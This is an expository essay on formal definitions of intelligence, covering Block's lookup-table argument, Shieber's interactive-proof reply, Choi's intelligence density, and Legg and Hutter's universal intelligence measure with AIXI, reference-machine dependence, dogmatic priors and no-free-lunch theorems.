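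One reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects even Block's negative claim and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. This argument needs a flaw in the machine's behaviour, but Block designed the machine to have none. An obvious candidate is that the machine can't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished their work. Block answers that they could choose to imitate a Robinson Crusoe who knows nothing of the last twenty-five years, and such a person can be perfectly intelligent.

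### The size of the table

Suppose the conversations are 1,000 characters long and the keyboard has 30 characters. Each place has 30 possibilities, so there are 30^1000, or about 10^1477, different strings. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If every atom could store a whole conversation, there would be room for only one in every 10^1397 conversations.

The tree needs less space because it stores only one reply to each thing the interrogator might type. If the interrogator types half of the characters, it still needs about 30^500, or 10^739, replies. The tree must include replies to nonsense, since a person would respond to nonsense too. Even if the interrogator promised to stick to ordinary English, the tree would be too large. English carries about one bit per character by Claude Shannon's estimate, so 500 characters allow about 2^500, or 10^150, different inputs, which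 is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Block discusses a similar estimate, 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation, and replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, even in a universe with unlimited storage. His reply seems right as an objection to a definition, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether an actual machine is intelligent.

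### What passing the test would show

The computer scientist Shieber (2007) takes up this practical question in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. He grants Block's logical point, which Shannon and John McCarthy had made briefly in 1956, and asks what one could conclude about a machine that passes the test and is no larger than the universe.

He borrows the idea of an interactive proof, in which a questioner sets random challenges to someone who claims an ability, and each success makes luck a less likely explanation. If a machine replies sensibly in at least 75 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, it can almost certainly handle at least half of all possible ones. A lookup table would therefore need replies for about half of all possible conversations, not just the thousand tested, and the storage required grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

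Shieber first estimates that the universe can store at most 10^200 bits, then cites work in quantum gravity that lowers the limit to about 10^120. Even under the larger limit, the universe could not store every possible conversation longer than about 670 bits. At one bit per character, that is 670 characters, or about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If the larger limit were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the length would rise only to about 4,000 characters. Block had speculated that the tapes might fit into a human head if matter were infinitely divisible, but according to Shieber the newer limit holds however finely matter divides.

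So a machine that passes enough short tests is almost certainly not a table. Block had anticipated a definition that adds a ban on exponential growth, and said that anyone who adopts it accepts psychologism, because the ban is a condition on internal processing. Shieber can agree and still argue that behaviour can show whether a machine meets the condition. How an agent succeeds may be part of what makes it intelligent, but a varied enough record of success can still be good evidence of how it succeeds.

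The evidence is only against memorisation, and Shieber says some other argument against the Turing test might work. Block sketches one in which a computer calculates the path of every particle in your body and makes a robot move as you would have. This computer needs no enormous table, and Block thinks it is arguably not intelligent, but he admits he has hardly argued for this. He also said that a computer working from a theory of your psychology is arguably not intelligent, but later told Shieber that this claim went too far.

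Evidence from conversations also depends on how people run the test. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other, as Jones did with his grandmasters' moves. The program contains no stored conversations and no information about English. It succeeds because its context includes a second intelligent speaker, and with only one judge it would have no replies to send. Shieber also warns against trusting transcripts, since the questioner may have kept to topics the programmers had prepared the machine to handle.

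### Efficient at what?

It is hard to say what makes processing good without referring to success in some context. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no goal might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This alone does not refute definitions that leave context out, because an agent could have intelligence it has not yet had a chance to show, just as a stone has a mass before anyone weighs it.

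Unlike a stone's mass, which is the same on any accurate scale, a program's efficiency depends on what it is used for. A program that compresses English text very well may do badly with photographs. Neither result is its true efficiency, and an overall figure would require weighting the different kinds of data. No program can losslessly shorten every string, because there are 2^n strings of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones. Efficiency in learning raises the same question of which tasks to count, and the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by that efficiency over a stated range of tasks.

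Some features of an agent, such as the size of its memory, can be measured without a task. But Block's machine has plenty of memory. Block's guess at what it lacks includes abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and it is hard to see how one could recognise good principles of problem solving without any problems.

### Counting outputs instead of successes

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a measure that is supposed to require no reward and no environment. The "intelligence density" of a system S is

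I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where C(S) is the length of the system's full description, including its program and stored data, and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if having one hardly shortens the shortest program that produces the other.

A table of the products of one-digit numbers has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 divided by 700, or about 0.01. Long multiplication needs this table and perhaps 100 bits of further rules, but it works for numbers of any length. Its density is 0.008 for one-digit numbers, about 0.8 for 100-digit numbers and about 8 for 1,000-digit numbers. Choi says that a system "knows" a domain if it can give more and more independent outputs as the problems get larger while its description stays the same length. A system that has to store each answer separately only memorises,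 and its density falls towards zero. Choi calculates a density of about 10^-400 for a version of Block's machine with 100-word conversations and a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

This partly explains the "richness" that Block left undefined, and it would rule out the table even in a universe large enough to hold it. The measure also distinguishes between systems that succeed equally well. An electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length needs more gates for every extra digit, so its density stays the same as the numbers grow. By Choi's definition, the circuit does not know addition, even though it always adds correctly.

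But Choi's measure still depends on context. Choi writes in the conclusion that it needs "no environment specification", but earlier makes both N and C relative to a domain, such as arithmetic or chess, and states that "intelligence is always intelligence with respect to some domain". The domain supplies inputs, as an environment would, but no rewards.

A drawback of leaving out rewards is that N counts wrong outputs as well as right ones. A program that multiplies two numbers and then adds seven would have nearly the same density as one that just multiplies. Choi accepts this and would call such a program badly calibrated, not unintelligent. Choi also admits that a source of truly random outputs passes the test for knowing. Only a standard of correctness can exclude it, and Choi says that correctness is always relative to a domain, since 1 + 1 = 0 is right in some number systems. Adding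 a standard of correctness to the definition turns the domain into a task.

Surroundings also matter in another way, because Choi includes the fixed program in C but not the working memory it uses, which can be outside the system. Hardly anyone can multiply two 100-digit numbers in their head, so a person's density keeps rising with the length of the numbers only if they have paper to write on. The writing paper plays roughly the same role for this person as the notebook did for Notto.

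### Intelligence before there are goals

Weinbaum and Veitas also want a definition without goals, but they don't base it on a feature of the agent. They object to any definition that assumes an agent, an environment and a goal from the start. In their view, general intelligence begins earlier, when something forms or identifies the problems it will go on to solve. A "universal goal" that includes every other goal would not help, because whatever served one part of it would harm another.

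They therefore treat intelligence as a process they call individuation. Elements that at first have no settled relations affect one another until a distinct individual emerges, along with its boundary, its surroundings and its values. Their main example is natural evolution. Organisms are very good solutions to problems, but one can see those problems only by watching the organisms live in their environments.

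Weinbaum and Veitas outline a measure of this process that combines two quantities. Integration is how strongly the states of a group's members depend on one another, compared with how strongly they depend on everything else. Operational complexity is how many distinct states the group as a whole can take. A hundred people who ignore one another have plenty of complexity but no integration. Chanting the same words would integrate them but leave very little complexity. Intelligence requires a balance of the two, but Weinbaum and Veitas do not specify the function that combines them, so the measure can't yet rank a group with more integration against one with more complexity.

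Weinbaum and Veitas's proposal avoids naming a goal. It still depends on context, because integration compares what happens inside a boundary with what happens across it, and the agent and its surroundings take shape together. It also implies that intelligence is almost everywhere. Weinbaum and Veitas attribute a limited kind to galaxies and rivers, while Choi gives a river a density close to zero, because its output, water flowing downhill, is nearly the same every time. Neither measure refers to a task, so the disagreement can't be settled by testing how well a river performs one.

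## A definition that adds up success over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turn this definition into a formula. An agent's score is the sum of what it achieves in every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. The formula doesn't refer to any particular context. But how simple an environment is depends on which computer runs its description, and changing the computer can reverse the ranking of two agents.

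### Actions, observations and rewards

The agent and the environment take turns indefinitely. The environment goes first, and on each of its turns it sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. For example, it might send "cold" with a reward of 0, "hot" with 0.3 or "warm" with 1.

An agent π is a rule that takes the whole history of the exchange so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. Anything can carry out the rule, including a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. An environment μ is a rule that takes the history, including the agent's latest action, and gives a probability for each possible observation and reward. In the coin game, which Legg and Hutter call the Two Coins Game, the observation is how the coins landed, and the agent gets it whether or not its guess earned a reward.

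The agent learns its goal from rewards, as a dog learns a trick from a trainer's treats. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent instead, but then each agent could have only one. Explaining the goal in words would exclude every agent without language. They admit that using rewards is slightly artificial, because in reality rewards don't come from the outside world. The pain of touching something hot, for example, arises inside the person who touches it. But an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

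### Why total reward can't exceed 1

The score requires a single number V(π, μ) for how well agent π does in environment μ. In an endless game, total reward can't be that number, because a player who wins half the rounds of the coin game and one who wins a quarter both accumulate an infinite sum. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, for example by a factor of 0.95 per round of delay. A reward of 0.7 then counts as about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 if a hundred. With this discount, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter object that for every such horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

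They restrict the environments instead. An environment counts only if its rewards can never add up to more than 1, whatever the agent does. V(π, μ) is then the agent's expected total reward. The ordinary coin game doesn't qualify, but a version whose stakes start at 50 cents and halve each round does. With fair coins, always guessing one head gives an expected total of 0.50, and always guessing two gives 0.25, the same figures as before.

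In this version, almost all of the reward comes in the first few rounds, so a player who needs fifty tosses to notice that the coins are loaded gains almost nothing from it. Another environment could give no reward until the millionth round. How much patience helps now varies by environment, and how much it helps overall depends on the weight each environment gets.

### Which environments count

Most possible environments have no finite description, so nobody could test an agent in them on a computer, and most have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore include only computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments can still involve chance, since a short program can give each side of a fair coin a probability of one half even though no program can predict how the coin will land.

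Some critics think this assumes too much about the world. Legg and Hutter answer that a computer could simulate, in this sense, every law of standard physics. Quantum computers solve some problems faster, but an ordinary computer could eventually compute anything they can. If someone discovered a physical process that no program could simulate, Legg and Hutter would expect a new theory of computation to follow and would rebuild the definition on it.

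"All contexts" thus means all computable environments with limited rewards. These include chess, worlds that give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, worlds that never give any reward, and infinitely many others that no person or machine will ever encounter.

### Weighting by the length of a program

Since infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter base the weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58 for k = 5. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, so a preference for simplicity is already part of what such tests count as intelligence.

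This preference can lead to disaster in a particular case. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who points at $10 notes one by one and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds a sensible player will keep saying yes, but the questioner has decided to shoot anybody who says yes in round 13. A dim player who has missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still think the sensible player is more intelligent, because intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows. They want a measure that rewards such choices on average, and they get it by giving simple environments more weight.

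The definition uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure simplicity. The complexity K of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a chosen reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string has a high complexity, because the shortest program that prints it is almost always about as long as the string itself. All computable environments can go into one numbered list, and the complexity of an environment is the complexity of its number.

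An environment that is complex in this sense isn't necessarily difficult. An intricate environment that always gives the maximum reward takes a long program to specify, but any agent succeeds in it.

An environment with complexity K(μ) gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment of 2 bits counts for 1/4 and one of 10 bits for 1/1,024. The weights of all the environments together come to no more than 1. The universal intelligence of an agent is

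Υ(π) = the sum, over every computable environment μ with limited rewards, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Nobody can calculate this number exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Legg and Hutter offer the measure as a definition that practical tests can only approximate.

### From random agents to AIXI

An agent that acts at random has a low score, because it can't exploit even the simplest regularity. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, also does badly. It succeeds at chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers adapted it.

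Legg and Hutter rank a very basic learner above Deep Blue. The learner keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation, takes that action nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. It fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for doing something different from last time, because it doesn't take its own previous action into account. A learner with a slightly longer memory can succeed there. But it will still do badly on a playground slide where resting at the bottom brings a small reward every round, while climbing brings nothing at first and a much larger reward the next round, because the agent has to look two rounds ahead. Each improvement raises the score, as one would hope. They don't know where a human would rank, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

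AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, gets the highest score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and starts by giving each the weight 2^(−K(μ)). As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the environments that made them likely. It then chooses the action with the highest long-run reward, using a weighted average over all the hypotheses. Υ measures this same average, so no agent can score higher. A specialist can still do better than AIXI in a particular environment. No computer could run AIXI, because it needs the exact complexities.

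The fact that AIXI ranks first under Υ is not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations.

Legg and Hutter would also accept Block's lookup table as intelligent if it scored highly, since they "simply do not care" whether an agent is efficient.

### Changing the reference machine

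Deep Blue's low score depends on chess having a long program, and the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, a program for chess could be a few bits long.

A toy case with three environments, A, B and C, shows how much this can matter. A specialist earns 1 in C and 0 in A and B. A generalist earns 0.6 in A, 0.6 in B and 0 in C.

| Environment | Specialist earns | Generalist earns | Complexity on machine 1 | Complexity on machine 2 |
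|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 2 bits | 10 bits |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| C | 1 | 0 | 10 bits | 2 bits |

On machine 1 the specialist scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The generalist scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/16), or about 0.19, which is 192 times as much. On machine 2 the specialist scores 0.25 and the generalist 0.6 × (1/1,024 + 1/16), or about 0.04. The specialist's score is now more than six times the generalist's, although both agents earn the same in each environment as before.

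Legg and Hutter knew that a change of machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be small in practice. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translation program, called a compiler. Switching machines therefore changes the complexity of any string by at most the length of a compiler, a result known as the invariance theorem. For a string with a complexity of a million bits, a difference of eight bits is negligible. But the score uses complexity as an exponent, so eight bits change a weight by a factor of 256, and a few bits make the most difference for the simplest environments, which have the largest weights.

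### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the reversal can be almost total and can affect AIXI itself. AIXI takes its prior, the weights it gives its hypotheses before it has observed anything, from a reference machine, so its expectations are strange if that machine is.

Leike and Hutter's main example is a dogmatic prior, which they build in three steps. First they pick a policy for AIXI to obey, which can be any policy that a program could carry out, such as always guessing one head. Next they describe a special environment. While the agent obeys the policy, this environment behaves as AIXI would ordinarily expect the world to. As soon as the agent disobeys, it gets a reward of 0 forever, which they call going to hell. Finally they choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. With a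 threshold of 0.01, the special environment has about 99 per cent of the weight and all the ordinary ones share the rest.

AIXI then obeys and, given its prior, has good reason to. It is almost certain that disobedience would bring nothing. Even if one of the ordinary environments is the real one, the most AIXI could get is 1, so its expected reward for disobeying is less than 0.01. AIXI therefore sticks to the policy as long as it expects the policy to bring more than 0.01. Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the special environment and the ordinary ones produce exactly the same observations as long as AIXI obeys, so it would have to disobey to find out that there is no hell.

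In the coin game with loaded coins, such an AIXI could see two heads in 81 per cent of the rounds and still keep guessing one, earning an average reward of about 0.18 per round. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns rewards for predicting bits. If the policy gets only every third bit right, so will AIXI, and an agent that guessed at random would do better.

Bad priors do much less damage to an agent that only predicts. If the task is to predict a sequence that some program could produce, a change of reference machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, because the agent sees the right answer after each prediction. But what AIXI sees depends on its own actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's thesis of the following year, states that for AIXI "there can be no invariance theorem".

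### How far the scores can move

Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions about the score from constructions of this kind.

The first is that an AIXI can come close to the lowest possible score. Some program already does, for instance one that stores the opening moves of an agent that tries to earn as little reward as possible. If AIXI is given a dogmatic prior with this program as its policy, it is perfect by its own weights but nearly the worst possible agent by the original ones.

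They can also leave AIXI as it is and change the weights in the score. They invent an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99.

Finally, any policy that a program can carry out, even doing nothing, gets close to the top intelligence score on some machine. Leike and Hutter show this by weighting the score with a dogmatic prior for that policy.

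For agents that care only about a limited number of rounds, they describe a machine on which every agent gets the same score. Each program for this machine begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions before they take effect. All scrambles count equally, so no action is better than another.

Leike and Hutter therefore call the measure, which Hutter helped invent, "entirely subjective". They mean that scores depend on the choice of reference machine, which can move an agent from nearly the bottom to nearly the top. Once someone has chosen a machine, every agent's score is fixed, but the theory gives no reason to choose one machine over another.

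The results show only that bad machines exist, not that a machine a programmer might choose without any particular agent in mind would rank a random agent above a good learner. Legg and Hutter had reported that the order of their simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. But it is hard to define "natural" without relying on the rankings one hoped to get.

### The search for a natural machine

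Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for example by allowing it only a few internal states and symbols. A related idea is to require short compilers between the chosen machine and some standard one. This would rule out a machine with a very short program for some bizarre and complicated environment.

But requiring a short compiler does little to rule out dogmatic machines. Leike and Hutter estimate that a program for the ordinary machine needs only 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine with a threshold of 0.01. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the length of the descriptions of the policy and the ordinary machine, and "do nothing" has a very short description. The requirement also presupposes a standard machine, which somebody still has to choose.

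The physicist Markus Müller tried to do without a standard machine. He considered how likely each universal machine is to simulate each other one, with short compilers making a simulation more likely. These probabilities define a random walk from machine to machine. If the proportion of time spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, that value would determine how much the machine should count. Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists. Leike and Hutter call the attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful", and propose that the machines behind their own bad priors can at least serve as examples of unnatural ones.

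Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, suggest that symmetry is desirable. They allow punishments as well as rewards, with values from −1 to 1. An agent that ignores both should then score 0, and an agent that seeks punishments exactly as another seeks rewards should get the negative of the other's score. They prove that a measure meets one condition if and only if it meets the other. This gives a reason to prefer some machines to others, but the proof does not single out one machine.

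Another reply is to accept that the machine is arbitrary and let the agents practise. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, argues that very powerful agents such as AIXI will do well on any machine if they can train on sample environments before the test. An ordinary AIXI whose favourite first move sent it to hell in one sample could try a different move in the next. But practice would not help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior if it kept obeying during training. Legg and Veness also concede that the choice of machine is important for more limited agents, which include every agent that anyone can build.

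One could also keep only the conclusions that hold for every reference machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to a philosophical question, describes this as normal practice in the field. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) follows this practice. It acknowledges that its theory replaces an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary reference machine, then proves, for every reference machine, a result about how agents resemble their environments.

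This works for many theorems, but not for ranking agents. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. So if two agents ever receive different rewards, the first does better in some environment and the second in another, and a suitable choice of machine can put nearly all the weight on either environment. Universal intelligence was meant to rank agents, but its ranking of any two such agents depends on the machine.

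### Why simple environments should count for more

Even if everybody agreed on a reference machine, the definition would still need an argument that simple environments deserve the most weight. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome Legg and Hutter's idea of judging intelligence by performance across many environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no "serious foundation" for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They also object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They add that science finds both simple and complex things everywhere, such as particles that combine into galaxies and molecules that combine into mammals.

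The complaint about vagueness has limited force here, because the length of the shortest program is an exact measure once the machine is fixed, though people can still disagree about which machine to use. The galaxies are also weak evidence of complexity. A few short laws can produce a very complicated universe, and Kolmogorov complexity measures the laws and starting conditions, not how complicated the result looks.

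Dominitz and Manski also criticise using Occam's razor to pick a single hypothesis when several fit the evidence, and would prefer predictions that cover all the plausible ones. AIXI avoids this problem by keeping every hypothesis that fits and weighting them differently. But the weights still need a justification, and the objection is strong on this point. Dominitz and Manski cite a defence of Occam's razor from machine learning theory, which shows that preferring simple hypotheses can be a good way to learn without assuming that the truth is simple. This defence supports a method of learning, but doesn't establish how often an agent will meet a simple environment.

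Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Only finitely many programs are shorter than a given length, and infinitely many are longer. If the weights add up to a finite total, the environments above some level of complexity must together have almost no weight. This doesn't determine the level. Every environment of up to a million bits could get the same weight, and then most of the weight would go to environments close to a million bits long. Halving the weight with every bit is a much stronger preference for simplicity, and it gives nearly all the weight to environments of at most a few dozen bits.

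Legg and Hutter could answer that they give simple environments more weight to reward agents that use Occam's razor, which they consider part of being intelligent, and not because they think such environments are more common. The weighting would then need no claim about the world, but an agent that prefers simple hypotheses would score well partly because the definition was designed to reward that preference.

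### The score in 2026

Researchers still use the measure. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence" and extend it to agents with goals other than reward. They also note that it is hard to prove such agents optimal in any objective sense.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the score to arrange AI systems along a scale in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report to which both of the score's inventors contributed. AGI, which they place at about the level of a median human, is partway up the scale, artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much higher, and AIXI is at the top. They call this use of the score "not literal". They don't calculate it for any system, and use it mainly as a reason to think that intelligence has no natural stopping point at the human level.

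Genewein and colleagues think the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, although theorists often treat it as irrelevant. They think the remedy may be to train systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible. They also mention the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. Anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of "current and future human interest", or give these more weight, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. AIXI also can't be part of any environment it considers, because it is not computable and the environments are, although theorists have recently extended the framework to deal with this.

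When Genewein and colleagues describe ASI in more detail, they specify a context instead of using the universal score. An ASI should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues fix the date because people become more capable as their tools improve, and people with no limit on their tools could match any ASI by first building one. Barack and Jaegle's point about comparing a machine with the people who can use it leads to the same precaution.

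*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how much energy intelligence requires, starts from Υ and then replaces it with a measure that can be calculated. It gives each task on a finite list a score from 0 to 1 and a weight, then adds up the weighted scores. The formula has the same form as Legg and Hutter's, but whoever applies it has to choose the tasks and their weights.

### All contexts as one context

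The universal score involves the same decision about what each environment is worth, but the decision is less visible. Choosing a reference machine means choosing which environments have short programs. Legg and Veness consider how different machines would affect the measure, and describe a case in which the probability of each challenge would match its likelihood in the real world, making the measure "a simulated version of reality". A score on such a machine would be very informative about how an agent would do on Earth, because the weighting had been chosen to match Earth.

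Alexander and colleagues prove that if the weights add up to 1 and the rewards stay within limits, an agent's weighted total score over all environments equals its expected reward in one particular environment. That environment behaves as if someone drew one of the original environments at random before the exchange began, with each environment's weight as its probability, and didn't tell the agent which one it had.

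In the toy case, machine 1 corresponds to a lottery that draws environment A with probability 1/4, B with probability 1/16 and C with probability about 1/1000, and otherwise gives a score of zero. The generalist's expected score is 0.19. Machine 2 swaps the probabilities of A and C, which lowers the generalist's expected score to 0.04.

So Υ(π) is also V(π, μ) for one very large μ, and the all-context definition gives the same number as a context-bound score for an agent in that lottery. Legg and Hutter's definition avoids singling out a human culture or a particular set of tasks, which helps when comparing a dog with a program. But the odds of the lottery are still a context. Reporting an agent's universal intelligence without naming the reference machine leaves out the same kind of information as reporting that a player earns 0.81 per round without mentioning that the coins are loaded.

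## Theorems on whether any agent can succeed in every context

No agent can succeed in every environment, and two environments are enough to prove it. An agent that could would get the top score under any weighting, so nobody would need to argue about reference machines.

In one environment, an agent that goes left on its first move gets the full reward forever, and an agent that goes right gets nothing forever. In its mirror image, the rewards are swapped. Both environments look the same before the first move, so the agent must go left with the same probability p in both. Its expected score is p in the original and 1 − p in the mirror image. The two scores add up to 1, so they can't both be above one half, and certain success in one environment means certain failure in the other.

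The environment that Leike and Hutter invented to defeat AIXI is of this kind. They also mention a simpler obstacle, an environment that gives no reward whatever the agent does, but an agent isn't at fault for failing where success is impossible. The left-right pair is more interesting because both environments are easy, and an agent that can only turn left gets a perfect score in one of them. The proof also confirms a version of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that no finite being could achieve every goal in every environment, and extends it to infinite beings.

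The proof depends on the agent being unable to undo its first move. If the agent could return and try the other direction, it would lose one round and do well from then on. So one might still hope for an agent that makes mistakes at first but eventually learns any environment.

### A sequence that each predictor always gets wrong

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computer program can succeed in every context, even when the only task is prediction and mistakes are never fatal. In this task, a program predicts the next bit of a sequence, receives the correct bit, and predicts again. For any such program, one can build a sequence by running the program and making each bit the opposite of its prediction. The program is wrong every time, although another program could produce the whole sequence. This is called a diagonal argument.

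Suppose a predictor guesses 0 for the first bit and then always predicts that the last bit will repeat. It gets every bit wrong on the simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A second predictor, which also starts with 0 but then always predicts the opposite of the last bit, gets only the first bit of that sequence wrong. However, it gets every bit wrong on the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on, where the first predictor makes only one mistake.

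Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, adds that the defeating sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program for it only has to run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction. A simple predictor therefore always fails on some simple sequence. Guessing at random doesn't help much, because a program can calculate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that bit. The predictor then does no better than a coin toss, or hardly any better.

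Legg also shows how complex a predictor must be to succeed broadly. Some simple predictors can learn very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence is a million random bits followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always guesses 0 will make no mistakes after the first million bits. But a predictor that can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of roughly n bits, even with unlimited time and data. Predictors of about that size exist for any n, so a large enough program can learn every sequence up to any chosen level of complexity.

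The argument covers only predictors that a computer can run. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it converges to correct predictions on all computable patterns, and observes that this is not so hard in theory. AIXI's incomputable mixture of hypotheses achieves it, but AIXI can still fail when it has to act. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) describes an environment that contains a table of everything AIXI might do in its first n steps. The environment gives AIXI a reward of 0 at each of these steps and some other agent a reward of 1.

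Some predictors are still better than others. Suppose someone patches the repeating predictor so that it guesses 1, 0, 1, 0 for as long as the data fit that pattern, and goes back to repeating as soon as they don't. The patched version eventually learns everything the original could learn, and the alternating sequence as well. But it is also a program, so it fails on some other sequence, and someone could add another patch. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, report that Gordon Belot proved results of this "better-but-no-best" kind for several types of prediction.

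### The no free lunch theorem

David Wolpert's 1996 no free lunch theorem seems to go further, since it implies that all learning methods are equally good on average. In the theorem, a learner sees the correct labels for some cases and is scored only on its predictions for the rest. If every possible way of labelling the cases has the same weight, every learner has the same expected error, which is one half when the labels are yes and no. Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem in 1997 for methods that search for the best of many options.

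For example, suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, so there are eight possible functions from days to answers. A learner hears Monday's and Tuesday's answers and predicts Wednesday's. Whatever it hears, exactly two functions still fit, one with yes on Wednesday and one with no. Any prediction is right for one of them and wrong for the other. So every learner is right for four of the eight functions.

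The result changes if the functions have different weights, for example if "always yes" and "always no" have a weight of 1/4 each and the other six functions have 1/12 each.

| Monday, Tuesday | Equal weights: Wednesday yes / no | Unequal weights: Wednesday yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 1/8 / 1/8 | 1/4 / 1/12 |
| yes, no | 1/8 / 1/8 | 1/12 / 1/12 |
| no, yes | 1/8 / 1/8 | 1/12 / 1/12 |
| no, no | 1/8 / 1/8 | 1/12 / 1/4 |

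The best learner now predicts that after two matching answers, the third will match too. It is right with probability 2/3, which is the sum of 1/4 + 1/4 from the matching rows and 1/12 + 1/12 from the mixed ones. A learner that predicts a different answer after two matching ones is right with probability 1/3.

Unequal weights do not always let a learner do better than one half. If "yes, yes, yes" and "yes, yes, no" had weights of 1/4 each and the others 1/12, the two entries in every row would still be equal, and every learner would again score one half. To do better, a learner needs Monday and Tuesday to carry some information about Wednesday.

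The theorem also depends on ignoring the cases the learner has already seen. If all three days counted, a learner that remembered the answers would be right about Monday, Tuesday and half of the Wednesdays, which is 5/6 of the time. One that always said yes would be right half the time. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that most learning theory counts familiar cases. So even with equal weights, learning helps if the same cases come up again.

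### The theorem applied to a measure of intelligence

In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011), Hibbard proved a no free lunch result for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure. The environments are machines with a finite number of internal states. A table gives the machine's next state, the observation and the reward for each state and each action by the agent. All machines with the same number of states have the same weight, and none can return to an earlier state. Under these conditions, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a highly capable agent and one that does nothing both get 0.5.

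The proof pairs each machine that gives a reward of 0 for a certain action in a certain state with a copy that gives 1 there and is otherwise identical. The agent can't tell the two apart before it reaches that state, so it is equally likely to get there and take that action in both. It also can't use what it learns to do better in that state later, because the state never comes back. Each 0 therefore has a matching 1, whatever the agent does.

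Hibbard argues that the physical universe satisfies the condition about states, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from repeating itself exactly. People still learn, because new situations resemble old ones. If every machine has the same weight, how an environment treats one situation has no connection to how it treats similar ones. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past, and suggests using programs in an ordinary programming language that handles numbers, with limits on program length.

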